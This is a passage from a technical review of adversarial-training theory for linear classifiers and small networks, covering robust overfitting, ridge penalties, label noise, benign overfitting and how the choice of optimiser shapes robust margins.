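They compare two sets of allowed perturbations. Inconsistent perturbations, the usual choice in practice, may change all the features. If an input's first feature is smaller than ε in absolute value, such a perturbation can move the input across the true boundary while its label stays the same. A standard Gaussian value lies within 0.1 of zero about 8 per cent of the time, so at ε = 0.1 the true classifier gets about 80 of 1,000 perturbed training examples wrong. Consistent perturbations must be orthogonal to θ\*, so they leave the first feature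 unchanged and never make a label wrong. Training with them requires knowing θ\*, but it allows a test with no noise of any kind.

Write w for the weights on the d − 1 irrelevant features. An inconsistent perturbation lowers each margin by $\epsilon(|\theta_1|+\|w\|_1)$, and a consistent one by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. Donhauser and colleagues always measure robust risk with consistent perturbations. If θ has length 1 and $\theta_1$ is positive, the two risks are

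$$R=\frac{\arccos\theta_1}{\pi},\qquad R_\epsilon=\Pr\big(\theta_1|Z|+\|w\|_2Z'\le\epsilon\|w\|_1\big),$$

where Z and Z′ are independent standard Gaussians. The standard risk depends only on the angle between θ and the truth, while the robust risk also depends on how widely w is spread. Suppose w has length 0.2, which gives a standard risk of 6.4 per cent. If w sits on a single feature, an attack of radius 0.1 raises the risk to about 7 per cent. If w is spread evenly over 400 features, the same attack raises it to about 31 per cent.

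### When a perfect robust fit exists

The data are robustly separable exactly when some θ with dual norm at most 1/ε gives every unaltered example a margin above 1. This is ordinary separability with a bound on the norm of the weights, and the bound shrinks as the attack strength ε grows.

The data in this model are always robustly separable when the labels are correct and the perturbations are consistent, because θ\* separates them. If perturbations are inconsistent or labels are wrong, θ\* fails on some examples, so a perfect fit has to use the irrelevant features, and whether such a fit exists depends on d/n.

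Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, proved that the change is abrupt for a different model, in which the two classes are Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ. As n and d grow at a fixed ratio, the probability of robust separability tends to 0 below a threshold value of d/n and to 1 above it. For features of variance 1, a Euclidean attack of radius ε and centres at distance V from the origin, the threshold is

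$$\min_b\ \mathbb E\Big(\epsilon\sqrt{1+b^2}-bV+\sqrt{1+b^2}\,Z\Big)_+^2 .$$

Here b is the weight along μ relative to the weight orthogonal to it, Z is a standard Gaussian, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. For V = 2, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Attack radius | Threshold in d/n | Features needed for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | about 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | about 170 |
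| 1 | 0.48 | about 480 |
| 2 | 2.3 | about 2,300 |

At radius 2, the adversary can move each class's centre to the midpoint between the two centres. If the classes are equally common, no linear classifier can then correctly classify more than half of new inputs under attack. But with 3,000 features and 1,000 training examples, some linear classifier almost certainly classifies every training example correctly under every allowed attack. Perfect robust accuracy on the training set is therefore weak evidence of robustness on new inputs.

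For other norms, the threshold depends on the spherical width of the set of weight vectors that fit the budget. This width is how far the set extends, on average, in a random direction. Donhauser and colleagues note that the same method gives a threshold for their own model when some labels are wrong.

### What happens as the penalty weakens

In the main experiment, Donhauser and colleagues used 1,000 training examples, 8,000 features (d/n = 8) and an attack radius of 0.1. They first trained with inconsistent perturbations and reduced the penalty λ from 10 to 0.00001. When λ was large, the smallest robust margin in the training set was negative, so the classifier misclassified some perturbed training examples. As λ fell, the smallest margin became positive and robust training accuracy reached 100 per cent. Reducing λ well beyond that point substantially increased both the standard and the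 robust risk.

Longer training had the same effect as a weaker penalty. With λ = 0, they ran gradient descent from zero for 500,000 steps, starting with a step size of 0.01 and doubling it every 30,000 steps until step 300,000. The smallest robust margin kept growing, but classifiers from earlier in the run had significantly lower standard and robust risks than the final one.

Inconsistent perturbations act like label noise, so fitting that noise could have explained these results. Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for values of d/n up to 8 with consistent perturbations, which create no wrong labels. Training with either kind of perturbation gave nearly the same robust risk, and the penalty lowered it in both cases, so wrong labels cannot be the cause.

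Adversarial training without a penalty was still far better than ordinary training. When Donhauser and colleagues trained on unaltered inputs with d above n, the robust risk was at its maximum. The ordinary max-margin classifier spreads its weight over nearly all the features. At d = 8,000, with the weight vector scaled to unit length, the absolute values of the weights sum to about 68, so an attack of radius 0.1 lowers every margin by nearly 7 standard deviations of the output. The classifier's standard risk is also about 41 per cent by the large-sample formulas, because a single useful feature is hard to find among 8,000 without a preference for sparse solutions.

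### The asymptotic theorem

Donhauser and colleagues also derive limits for the two risks as n and d grow at a fixed ratio. They let the attack radius shrink as $\epsilon=\epsilon_0/\sqrt d$, with $\epsilon_0$ constant. If a vector w has fixed Euclidean length and is spread over d features, its absolute weights sum to order √d, so the effect of an attack with constant radius would grow without limit. In replies to the paper's reviewers, Donhauser argued that the radius must shrink to keep robust margins from vanishing, and that the resulting predictions are close to simulations of finite size.

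The proof, like Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's, uses the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, which replaces the n × d matrix of random inputs with two random vectors of lengths n and d without changing the limiting solution. Averages over many independent entries then become expectations, and a problem with thousands of weights becomes one with six unknown numbers, or seven for the limit λ → 0. The solution gives the weight on the true feature, the Euclidean length of w and the scaled sum of the absolute values of its entries, which together determine both risks.

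For the classifier without a penalty, the result has a simpler equivalent. Scale θ so that the weight on the true feature is 1, and let g be a vector of d − 1 independent standard Gaussians. Up to terms that vanish in the limit, all n training examples can have a robust margin of at least m if some w with $\langle g,w\rangle>0$ satisfies

$$n\,\mathbb E\big(m+\epsilon\|w\|_1-|Z|-\|w\|_2Z'\big)_+^2\ \le\ \langle g,w\rangle^2 .$$

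In the bracket, $|Z|$ is the margin an example gets from the true feature, and $\|w\|_2Z'$ is the random interference from the other features. The positive part is the example's shortfall, which must be made up by fitting that example individually. The right-hand side measures how much individual fitting w allows. The robust max-margin classifier uses the w that maximises $m/\sqrt{1+\|w\|_2^2}$.

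Under the theorem's scaling, an inconsistent perturbation reduces the margin by an extra $\epsilon_0|\theta_1|/\sqrt d$, which tends to zero, so the theorem covers both kinds of perturbation. With $\epsilon_0$ set to match the main experiment, the radius would be 0.01 at d = 800,000, and only 0.8 per cent of the perturbed examples could cross the boundary. However, the evidence that boundary crossings do not matter at radius 0.1 comes from the simulations.

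The theorem gives the exact limit of each risk but doesn't establish which is lower. Donhauser and colleagues solved the equations numerically at radius 0.05 and compared λ = 1 with λ → 0 for several values of d/n up to 8. The penalised classifier had the lower robust risk, and simulations with 1,000 examples followed the predicted curves. At small d/n the equations were numerically unstable. *Maximizing the Robust Margin Provably Overfits on Noiseless Data* (Donhauser, Tifrea and colleagues, 2021), a workshop version of the work, describes the benefit of the penalty as proved. The proof covers the limiting formulas, but the benefit was found by solving them numerically at particular settings.

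### Average margin and smallest margin

Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that the ridge penalty helps because it changes which margins matter. Minimising the penalised loss is equivalent to minimising the loss subject to a limit on the length of θ, and a larger λ means a tighter limit.

When θ is very short, every margin is close to zero, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line with slope −1/2. All examples then have equal influence, and training maximises the average robust margin,

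$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^ny_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle-\epsilon\|w\|_1 ,$$

for a given length of θ. The solution has a closed form. The weight on an irrelevant feature is proportional to the average of that feature times the label, moved towards zero by ε and set to zero if the average is smaller than ε. With 1,000 examples, these averages have a standard deviation of 0.032. A radius of 0.1 is about 3.2 of these standard deviations, so only about 12 of the 7,999 irrelevant features keep any weight. The average for the true feature is about 0.80.

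When θ has a large norm, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the logistic loss, as in ordinary training on separable data. Training then increases the smallest robust margin, even if this reduces the margins of most other examples. In high dimensions the inputs are nearly orthogonal, so raising many individual margins requires putting weight on many features.

The true classifier's margin on an example is the absolute value of the first feature. This averages 0.80, but the smallest among 1,000 examples is typically about 0.001. Maximising the smallest margin therefore leads away from the true classifier.

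The following table compares the two extremes for 1,000 examples, consistent perturbations and radius 0.1. Its entries come from the closed form for very strong penalties and from an approximate solution of the large-sample condition for λ → 0, not from published results. All margins are for weight vectors of length 1.

| d/n | Penalty | Sum of absolute weights | Average robust margin | Smallest robust margin | Standard risk (%) | Robust risk (%) |
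|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Very strong | 1.0 | 0.80 | −0.03 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | None | 3.2 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 5 | 18 |
| 8 | Very strong | 1.1 | 0.80 | −0.08 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 8 | None | 4.8 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 7 | 30 |

At d/n = 8, removing the penalty raises the smallest margin from slightly negative to clearly positive, but it also raises robust risk from about 2 to about 30 per cent. The unpenalised classifier's smallest robust margin is larger at d/n = 8 than at d/n = 2, so extra features make it look better on the training set, but its robust risk is also higher.

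In noiseless regression at the same d/n, the best penalty cut robust risk by only 8 per cent, and did so by erasing nearly all of the signal. Here even an extremely strong penalty doesn't erase the signal, because it shrinks θ, and rescaling θ doesn't change any prediction.

Donhauser and colleagues' simulations at d/n = 8 agree with the conjecture. As λ fell, the ratio of the sum of absolute weights to the Euclidean length rose together with the robust risk. On the training examples, the classifier with λ = 5 had a higher average robust margin and a lower minimum than the one with λ → 0. Some link between sparsity and robust risk is expected, since $\|w\|_1$ appears in the formula for robust risk. The conjecture concerns whether a weaker penalty leads to a denser solution. The closed form and the approximate solution support this at the two extremes of λ, but no proof covers the values in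 between.

The benefit also depends on the radius. With a radius of 0.05 in both training and testing, and d/n = 8, the same approximate calculation gives a robust risk of about 63 per cent without a penalty and 51 per cent with a very strong one. Standard risk hardly differs, at about 20 and 19 per cent. Both classifiers do much worse than at radius 0.1, even though the test attack is weaker, because a smaller training radius does less to suppress features that match the labels by chance. A radius of 0.05 is only 1.6 standard deviations of the chance averages, so about 900 irrelevant features keep some weight even under a very strong penalty.

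### The cost of raising the smallest margins

A rough estimate, which is not in the paper by Donhauser and colleagues, shows why a larger smallest margin is so expensive. Suppose training raises the margins of k examples by an amount m, using only the irrelevant features. If $u_i$ is the irrelevant part of input i, with squared length close to d, a simple way to do this is to add

$$\frac md\sum_{i=1}^k y_iu_i$$

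to the weights. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, this raises each of the k margins by about m and hardly changes the others. Each entry of the added vector is a sum of k independent Gaussian terms, so its standard deviation is m√k/d and its average size is √(2/π) times that. Adding up d entries gives a sum of absolute weights of $m\sqrt{2k/\pi}$. If the existing weights on these features are zero, the attack therefore lowers the margin of every example by a further

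$$\epsilon m\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi}} .$$

The number of features cancels. For ε = 0.1 and k = 80, which is roughly the number of examples that an inconsistent perturbation can move across the boundary, every example loses 0.71m of robust margin. The 80 chosen examples also gain m, so their robust margins rise by 0.29m. The average robust margin over all 1,000 examples falls by 0.63m, but the smallest rises as long as the other 920 have enough margin to spare.

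A training procedure that responds only to the smallest margins would make this change, while one that weighs all examples equally would not. The added weights fit particular training examples, so they don't help on average on a new input, but the attack still exploits them in full.

By the same estimate, this simple method lowers the margin under attack even for the chosen examples once k exceeds $\pi/(2\epsilon^2)$, or about 157 at ε = 0.1. Training can do better by concentrating the added weight on features that happen to agree with the labels of many of the chosen examples. In the approximate solution for d/n = 8, the unpenalised classifier puts weight on about 500 irrelevant features, and nearly half of the training examples share the smallest margin. With the classifier scaled to unit length, the attack then reduces the margin of every input, whether from the training set or new, by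 about 0.39.

### Why wrong labels can help

If maximising the smallest margin causes the problem, preventing a perfect robust fit might help. Donhauser and colleagues tested this by flipping up to 50 per cent of the training labels in the setting with 1,000 examples, 8,000 features and consistent perturbations of radius 0.1. They trained without a penalty and averaged the risks over five data sets.

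With few flipped labels, the data remained robustly separable and training still reached a loss of zero. With more, no perfect robust fit existed and the final training loss was positive. In this case, a moderate number of flipped labels gave a lower robust risk than that of the robust max-margin classifier trained on entirely correct labels.

When data are not robustly separable, the adversarial loss has a finite minimiser, as Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove for their mixture model. The weights stop growing, so examples with larger margins keep some influence on the solution. The errors thus have part of the effect of a regularisation penalty. Donhauser and colleagues point to a similar result by Lee and Barber, who found in 2021 that corrupted labels can also reduce standard risk.

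Donhauser and colleagues say they do not recommend adding wrong labels. At every noise level they tried, training with the best ridge penalty gave a lower robust risk than training without one. A penalty limits the length of θ directly, whereas wrong labels do so only by adding false information.

Large inconsistent perturbations, which make some labels wrong, have a similar effect. In experiments with 500 features and either 200 or 1,000 examples, consistent and inconsistent perturbations gave similar robust risks at small radii, but at large radii unpenalised training with inconsistent perturbations gave the lower robust risk. For 1,000 examples, Donhauser and colleagues attributed this to the training loss no longer vanishing. A practitioner who compared only unpenalised models could wrongly conclude that inconsistent perturbations are better for training.

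### When the penalty is needed

The evidence for a penalty is strongest when training is adversarial, the attack is per-coordinate, the true model is sparse, and d/n is large enough for a perfect robust fit.

When Donhauser and colleagues repeated the simulation with Euclidean perturbations of radius 0.5, a penalty gave almost no improvement in either risk, although both risks were large. Such an attack does not favour sparse vectors over dense ones, so they expected the trained direction to be close to that of ordinary training whatever the penalty. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi likewise find that on robustly separable mixture data, adversarial training leaves standard accuracy unchanged under a Euclidean attack but lowers it under a per-coordinate one. In regression, however, a ridge penalty helps against a Euclidean attack, because there the length of θ affects the error.

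The effect was also absent when Donhauser and colleagues simulated ordinary training on unaltered inputs, where neither risk was worse without a penalty. For d above n, the robust risk was too high for a useful comparison. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) show in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* that, for some perceptible perturbations, adversarial training can increase robust error when training data are scarce.

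The different parts of the argument have different support:

- **Proved:** the limits of both risks, for Gaussian features of equal variance, a truth on one feature and a radius proportional to 1/√d. The result extends to a fixed fraction of flipped labels.
- **Computed or simulated:** the benefit of the penalty itself, the similar benefit of early stopping, the effect of flipped labels and the lack of benefit under a Euclidean attack.
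- **Conjectured:** the explanation that a ridge penalty helps by favouring a large average margin and a sparser solution.

None of these results covers a ground truth that depends on many features, where a preference for sparse weights could cause errors. On some mixture data, adversarial training can fit wrong labels without much harm. Ridge is also an indirect way to obtain sparse weights. Donhauser and colleagues chose it because, as λ → 0, it converges to the same classifier as unpenalised gradient descent.

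## When adversarial training can fit noisy labels safely

Adversarial training without a penalty can fit wrong labels and still come close to the lowest possible robust risk. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove this in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* for two clouds of inputs whose centres lie far apart. In their data, almost no example lies near the true boundary, and the dimension is so high that the model can fit each wrong label separately. Neither condition holds for the data on which Donhauser and colleagues found that a penalty helps. Even for the two clouds, a simple estimate suggests that a penalty can lower the robust risk further when some labels are wrong.

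### Two clouds with some wrong labels

As in the earlier classification model, an input with true label y is yμ + z, where z has d independent features with light tails. At most a fraction f of the labels are wrong, and the errors may depend on the input. Test labels contain errors too, so if exactly a fraction f are wrong, even a perfect classifier has a risk of f.

Chen and colleagues run gradient descent from zero on the exponential loss. The adversary may move each input by up to ε in an $\ell_p$ norm, for any finite p of at least 1. The per-coordinate attack is the limit as p tends to infinity, which the theorem does not formally include. The theorem requires very small steps and four further conditions:

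- d is at least a large multiple of both n² ln n and n‖μ‖².
- ‖μ‖² is at least a large multiple of both ln n and $\epsilon\|\mu\|_*$.
- f is below a small constant.
- ε is below a constant, and small enough that some linear classifier gets every perturbed training example right.

The first condition is demanding. For 1,000 examples, n² ln n is already about 7 million.

After long enough training, the bounds are

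$$\text{standard risk}\le f+e^{-cA^2},\qquad \text{robust risk}\le f+e^{-c(A-\epsilon d^{s})^2},\qquad A=\frac{\|\mu\|_2^2-4\epsilon\|\mu\|_*}{(c'+\epsilon)\sqrt d},$$

where c and c′ are positive constants. The exponent s is zero for p up to 2 and 1/2 − 1/p above that. The robust bound is useful only while A is well above $\epsilon d^s$.

If n and ε stay fixed and ‖μ‖ grows like $d^r$, with $1/4 < r \le 1/2$, then A grows without limit under a Euclidean attack and both risks approach f. For p above 2, the factor $d^s$ grows with the dimension, so the largest safe radius is smaller.

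### Why the wrong labels do little harm

The proof uses the signed inputs $y_ix_i$, each of which has a squared length of order d. The inner product of any two is far below d/n, so they are nearly orthogonal. The inner product of a signed input with μ is roughly ‖μ‖² if its label is correct and −‖μ‖² if it is wrong.

Each gradient step adds $a_iy_ix_i$ for every example, where the weight $a_i$ falls exponentially as the margin grows. If a wrongly labelled example has a much larger weight than the rest, the next step raises its margin in proportion to $a_id$, while the other examples together change it by much less. Its weight then falls back towards theirs. Chen and colleagues use this argument to show that the largest weight never exceeds a constant multiple of the smallest.

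A small fraction of wrong labels therefore has only a small share of the total weight. For each unit of total weight, $\langle\theta,\mu\rangle$ grows by at least $\|\mu\|_2^2/4-\epsilon\|\mu\|_*$, while the length of θ grows by at most order √d. The ratio of the two is, up to a constant factor, A, which measures the margin that the shared direction μ gives a new, correctly labelled input, relative to the random variation in the output. The attack then subtracts at most $\epsilon d^s$.

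The bound on the length of θ is loose because it allows for all n signed inputs pointing the same way, whereas the sum of n nearly orthogonal vectors is about √n times shorter. Cao and colleagues use this near-orthogonality when there is no attack, and their exponent is better by a factor of n.

For p above 2, the proof also has a gap. Chen and colleagues bound the attack's effect on the ratio of weights by a multiple of nεd, but the next line of the 2021 proof omits the factor d. With the factor restored, the argument works only for radii of order 1/n. For p up to 2, including the Euclidean attack, a sharper bound of order nε√d holds and is small enough because d is well above n².

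### Simulations with small attacks

Chen and colleagues simulated 50 training examples with 10 per cent wrong labels and standard Gaussian features, and set all entries of μ to the same value. They took 1,000 gradient steps of size 0.001 and averaged the results over ten runs. The attack radius was 0.1 for the Euclidean attack and 0.01 for the per-coordinate one.

The outcome depended on how fast the signal grew with dimension. When ‖μ‖ was $d^{0.2}$, both risks fell at first and then rose as d increased to about 2,500. When it was $d^{0.3}$ or $d^{0.4}$, both fell steadily towards 10 per cent, the lowest possible value. Training error was zero throughout. Since n² ln n is about 9,800 for 50 examples, all these dimensions are below the theorem's range, so benign behaviour can begin at lower dimensions than the theorem guarantees.

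They then varied the radius at d = 200, with ‖μ‖ equal to $d^{0.3}$, or about 4.9. The Euclidean radii were 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, and the per-coordinate radii were 0.001, 0.01 and 0.02. Larger radii generally raised the robust risk but hardly changed the standard risk. The largest Euclidean radius was only 4 per cent of ‖μ‖, so these runs do not test strong attacks.

In the version published in 2023, Chen and colleagues also trained an 18-layer network adversarially on CIFAR-10. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the images and kept only those that were likely under the mixture. Overfitting was much milder on the filtered images than on the full set, and almost harmless when the task was to tell airplanes from automobiles. However, such a filter may also remove unusual or hard images, so the improvement may not come from the Gaussian shape of the data.

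### Close to the optimum, but still improvable

None of the linear simulations includes a penalty, but its effect can be roughly estimated for Euclidean attacks, although the paper does not do so. Under these attacks, adversarial training converges to the ordinary max-margin direction, so the earlier calculation for 100 examples, 40,000 Gaussian features, ‖μ‖ = 10 and 10 per cent wrong labels still applies. On new inputs, the classifier's margin averages 3.43 standard deviations of its output, and an attack of radius ε reduces that number by ε.

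A very strong ridge penalty instead makes θ proportional to the average of the signed inputs. This average is 0.8μ plus random variation of squared length d/n = 400, so its margin on new inputs averages 80/√(64 + 400) = 3.71 standard deviations. The two classifiers have these error rates on true test labels:

| Attack radius | No penalty (%) | Very strong penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
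| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 33 | 24 |

A classifier built from the true μ would make almost no errors at any of these radii. At radius 1, the unpenalised classifier's error rate is within one percentage point of that optimum, yet adding the penalty removes more than half of its errors. At radius 3, neither the penalised nor the unpenalised classifier is close to the optimum.

Even with the penalty, the classifier memorises the wrong labels. The average of the signed inputs also gives every wrongly labelled training example a positive margin, because the example's own contribution of about 400 outweighs the −80 from μ. The penalty helps because it gives wrong labels the same weight as correct ones, whereas the max-margin classifier has to give them more. If every label is correct, the two classifiers point in the same direction in this approximation, and the penalty has no benefit.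 The difference also disappears when d is much larger than n‖μ‖².

Without a penalty, the model can fit every training example under perturbations of radius up to about 21, even though no classifier can do better than chance on new inputs once the radius reaches 10.

### From linear models to two-layer networks

Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, object that Chen and colleagues do not show that the robust training error is small. The convergence theorem of Li and colleagues and the assumption that a perfect robust fit exists imply that the error is small in the limit, but Chen and colleagues do not show how fast it falls.

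Wang and colleagues prove both parts for two-layer networks trained with the logistic loss under a Euclidean attack. They use the same two clouds, and they start from very small weights and train only the first layer. Every perturbed training example is on the correct side of its given label after the first step, and the robust training loss then falls to any chosen level. With enough signal, the robust test error is at most

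$$f+2\exp\!\Big(-c\Big(\frac{\|\mu\|_2^2}{C}\sqrt{\frac nd}-\epsilon\Big)^2\Big),$$

provided the term in the inner brackets is not negative. This bound includes the factor of n that Chen and colleagues' bound lacks. In the worked example, $\|\mu\|_2^2\sqrt{n/d}$ is 5, so the largest radius it can cover is 5/C, well below the radius of 10 at which every classifier fails.

In simulations with 10 per cent of the labels wrong, the robust training loss went to zero and the robust test error approached 10 per cent. A weaker signal, more features or a larger radius relative to ‖μ‖ increased the robust test error.

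### A simplified vision transformer

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and computes attention weights from them, which set how much each patch contributes to the output. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model with one attention layer followed by a fixed linear output. Each input has M patches of d numbers. One patch is a signal vector, and the two classes have orthogonal signals of the same length ‖μ‖. The other patches are Gaussian noise, orthogonal to both signals.

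All the labels are correct, so any overfitting is to the noise patches. This would not count as benign overfitting under Wang and colleagues' definition, which requires that no available classifier has an error near zero.

Let S be the length of the signal divided by the typical length of a noise patch. The adversary may move every patch by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. Zhang and colleagues find two ranges of radius in which training succeeds:

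- Up to order ‖μ‖/ln h, where h is the width of the attention layer, attention learns to favour the signal patch. This requires nS² to be at least a constant.
- From there up to a constant fraction of ‖μ‖, attention stays nearly equal across patches and the model behaves like a linear one. It then needs a stronger signal or more data, and about M times as many steps.

In both ranges the robust training loss reaches its target, and the robust test error is at most $\exp(-c\,dS^2(1-\epsilon/\|\mu\|_2)^2)$. The adversary's radius, as a constant fraction of ‖μ‖, must be below 1/√2 (about 0.71) because the two signals are √2‖μ‖ apart. An adversary with a radius of ‖μ‖/√2 can move either signal to the midpoint, and no classifier can then beat guessing. Zhang and colleagues prove a weaker limit, that the robust error is at least 25 per cent once the radius reaches ‖μ‖.

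Zhang and colleagues tested three attack radii on 25 training examples with two patches each, d = 1,024 and S = 16. At 0.02‖μ‖, the training loss went to zero and attention concentrated on the signal patch. At 0.1‖μ‖, the loss also went to zero, but more slowly, and attention stayed spread out. At 0.5‖μ‖, the loss did not fall. They link this failure to their theorem, but the theorem only covers radii of at least ‖μ‖. A simpler explanation is that the adversary can perturb both patches, while only one contains the signal. With equal attention, the attack outweighs the signal once the radius exceeds ‖μ‖/(2√2), or about 0.35‖μ‖.

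A second experiment used 2 to 22 training examples, 16 patches and a radius of 0.05‖μ‖. Test accuracy was high only when nS² was large enough, as the theorem predicts. More examples or less added noise also improved robust accuracy on three image collections, including for a full-sized pretrained transformer with only its last attention layer trained. Many other theories would predict these trends. The small experiments are also far outside the theorem's conditions, which for 25 examples and a width of 512 require d to be well above 320,000.

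### Why the two linear settings disagree

In the setting of Donhauser and colleagues, the true classifier's smallest margins are close to zero, and raising them moves the trained classifier away from the true one. In the two-cloud example with ‖μ‖ = 10, the smallest margin among 1,000 correctly labelled examples is about 6.8. Since all of them have large margins along μ, maximising the average margin and maximising the smallest margin give similar directions.

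The signals also differ greatly in strength. With one informative feature, each class centre is only 0.80 from the origin, whereas the growth condition of Chen and colleagues requires ‖μ‖ to be well above $d^{1/4}$, which is about 9.5 for d = 8,000. Their near-orthogonality argument also requires d to be above n² ln n, so 1,000 examples are far too many at that dimension.

Sparsity matters most under a per-coordinate attack. If μ has length 10 and is spread evenly over 40,000 features, each entry is 0.05, and an attack of that size removes the whole signal even from the best classifier. Even a radius of 0.01 moves a dense classifier's output about 1.6 standard deviations toward the wrong class. With a signal this spread out, near-optimal robust risk is possible only at very small radii.

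The table compares the two settings. Its risks for one informative feature are the earlier approximate values at d/n = 8.

| | One informative feature | Two distant clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Margins of the true classifier | Many close to zero | Close to ‖μ‖ when labels are correct |
| True vector | Sparse | Sparse or dense |
| Wrong training labels | None | A small fraction |
| Attack radius | 0.1 per feature | Small relative to the signal |
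| Robust risk without a penalty | About 30 per cent | Close to the fraction of wrong labels |
| Effect of a very strong penalty | Risk falls to about 2 per cent | Small gain with wrong labels, none with correct ones (estimate for a Euclidean attack) |

Chen and colleagues' theorem supports only the entry for two clouds without a penalty. An upper bound near the optimum limits how much a penalty could help, but it doesn't rule out a small improvement.

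## Matching the penalty to the attack

A per-coordinate attack lowers a linear model's margins in proportion to the sum of its absolute weights, whereas gradient descent and the ridge penalty favour weights with a small Euclidean length. As a result, one model can be much less robust than another that fits the training data equally well. A penalty on absolute weights, a different optimiser or a different parameterisation of the same model can remove this mismatch. Whether that helps depends on how many features matter, how strong the attack is and how much data there is.

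### Two vectors of equal length

With d = 100 independent Gaussian features of variance 1, the sparse weight vector (1, 0, …, 0) and the dense weight vector (0.1, …, 0.1) both have Euclidean length 1, so a ridge penalty is the same for both. The absolute weights sum to 1 for the sparse vector and 10 for the dense one, so a per-coordinate attack with ε = 0.1 lowers their margins by 0.1 and 1 respectively. Both vectors produce outputs with standard deviation 1, so the attack changes the dense vector's output by as much as the size of a typical output.

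Suppose one of the two vectors gives every input its correct label. The table shows each vector's robust risk as a classifier when the adversary may change every feature and the label stays fixed.

| Truth | Attack radius | Sparse classifier (%) | Dense classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0 | 0 | 47 |
| Sparse | 0.01 | 0.8 | 51 |
| Sparse | 0.1 | 8 | 82 |
| Dense | 0 | 47 | 0 |
| Dense | 0.01 | 47 | 8 |
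| Dense | 0.1 | 51 | 68 |

When the true weight vector is dense and the attack radius is 0.01, the dense classifier performs far better than the sparse one, although the attack reduces its margin by ten times as much. At a radius of 0.1, neither classifier does better than guessing, because the attack can move 68 per cent of inputs across the true boundary. A small sum of absolute weights limits the damage from an attack, but it helps only if some weight vector with a small sum also predicts well.

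### Bounds for the two constraints

Tsilivis and colleagues compare the two constraints for classifiers that fit every perturbed training example. They assume that some true vector θ\* classifies every allowed version of every input correctly. Scale θ\* so that all these margins are at least 1. Under a per-coordinate attack, and up to constants, the bounds on robust risk are

$$\frac{\|\theta^*\|_1}{\sqrt n}\Big(\max_i\|x_i\|_\infty\sqrt{\ln d}+\epsilon\Big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\|\theta^*\|_2}{\sqrt n}\Big(\max_i\|x_i\|_2+\epsilon\sqrt d\Big),$$

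plus a term of order 1/√n that is the same for both. Here $\|x_i\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute feature of input i. The left bound applies to the robust max-margin solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, and the right bound to the one with the smallest Euclidean length.

The bounds use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can match random labels of ±1. The attack subtracts the same amount, $\epsilon\|\theta\|_1$, from every margin, so it adds a term to the complexity equal to that amount times the average of n random signs. This average is of order 1/√n. A limit on Euclidean length still allows a weight vector spread evenly over all d features, whose absolute weights sum to √d times its length, and this produces the factor √d in the right-hand bound.

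The next table gives both bounds for d = 512, leaving out constants and the 1/√n factor. A dense vector has 512 entries of size about 1, and a sparse one has four such entries.

| True vector | Inputs | Small sum of absolute weights | Small Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 1,280 + 512ε | 512 + 512ε |
| Sparse | Dense | 10 + 4ε | 45 + 45ε |
| Dense | Sparse | 1,280 + 512ε | 45 + 512ε |
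| Sparse | Sparse | 10 + 4ε | 4 + 45ε |

When both the ground truth and the inputs are sparse, the Euclidean constraint gives the smaller bound without an attack, but the absolute-value constraint does once the attack radius ε exceeds about 0.15. When the ground truth is dense and the inputs are sparse, the Euclidean constraint gives the smaller bound at every radius. The absolute-value constraint is therefore not always the better choice, even under a per-coordinate attack.

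These are upper bounds, and some are too loose to limit an error rate. With 1,000 examples, dense inputs and a dense ground truth, both bounds exceed 16. Only the comparison between them is informative, and simulations contradict part of it.

### Changing the optimiser

Steepest descent generalises gradient descent to other norms. Each step is the move of a given small size that lowers the loss fastest. If size means Euclidean length, this is gradient descent. If size means the sum of absolute changes, the best move changes only the weight with the largest gradient, and the method is coordinate descent. If size means the largest single change, every weight moves by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss, and the method is sign descent.

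Tsilivis and colleagues prove that on robustly separable data, steepest descent with infinitesimal steps and the exponential loss maximises

$$\min_i\frac{y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle-\epsilon\|\theta\|_*}{\|\theta\|}$$

in the limit, from any starting point. The attack determines the dual norm in the numerator, while the optimiser determines the norm in the denominator.

Let γ be the largest possible value of this ratio. The proof shows that the gradient, measured in the dual of the optimiser's norm, is at least γ times the loss L. As a result, ln(1/L) rises by at least γ for every unit of distance the weights travel. The smallest robust margin is never below ln(1/L), and the weights cannot grow by more than the distance they travel. The limit of the ratio is therefore at least γ, and since γ is the maximum, the ratio converges to γ.

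One training example shows how the optimisers differ. Let x = (2, 1) with label +1. If both weights are positive, an attack of radius ε turns the input into (2 − ε, 1 − ε). The limiting directions are:

| Attack radius | Coordinate descent | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Between 1 and 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

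Above a radius of 1, the adversary can more than cancel the smaller feature, so all three optimisers drop it. Optimisers generally agree at large radii. Tsilivis and colleagues show that at the largest radius that still allows robust separation, the maximum robust margin is zero in every norm, so every separating direction is a max-margin direction for every optimiser. The choice of optimiser should therefore matter most at intermediate radii.

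### Changing the architecture

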